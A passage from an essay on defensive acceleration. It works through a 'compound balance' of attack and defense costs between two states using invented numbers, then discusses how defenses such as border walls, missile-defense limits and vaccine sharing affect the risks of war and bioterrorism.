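Critics of defensive acceleration also object that a new technology can't improve the offense-defense balance in general, because the balance depends on who attacks whom. Two rival states have two balances, one for each direction of attack, and improving one may not make war less likely.

Suppose that when country A attacks country B, A has to spend $3 for every $1 that B spends on defense. This 3:1 ratio favors the defender. When B attacks A, B spends only $1 for every $6 that A needs for defense, a ratio of 1:6. Multiplying the two gives what the critics call the compound balance:

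3/1 × 1/6 = 3/6 = 1/2, or 1:2

A result below 1 means that both countries do relatively better by attacking. Attacking costs A three times as much as defending costs B, and defending costs A six times as much as attacking costs B. B has the advantage either way, but its advantage is twice as large when it attacks. The situation would look stable to anyone who considered only B's strong defenses.

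If A builds fortifications that bring the 1:6 down to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and both countries have more reason to stay on the defensive. But the fortifications could make things worse elsewhere. A third country might have a contagious biological weapon that it has never used against A for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. If A's new border wall also keeps A's people from leaving, the third country has less reason to fear this.

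The example shows that a defense can be dangerous, but not how often this happens, since all the numbers are invented. A low ratio also doesn't mean that either country wants a war. The objection is much weaker for lone terrorists, because the roles of attacker and defender are fixed and obvious when one person releases a pathogen, and cleaning the air in a school doesn't threaten anyone.

Between states, it matters who has the defense. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses by treaty in 1972, because a country with good enough defenses could strike first without fearing retaliation. Similarly, if only one country had a vaccine, it could release the disease in relative safety. Sharing the vaccine with everyone would remove that advantage and protect more people from terrorists.
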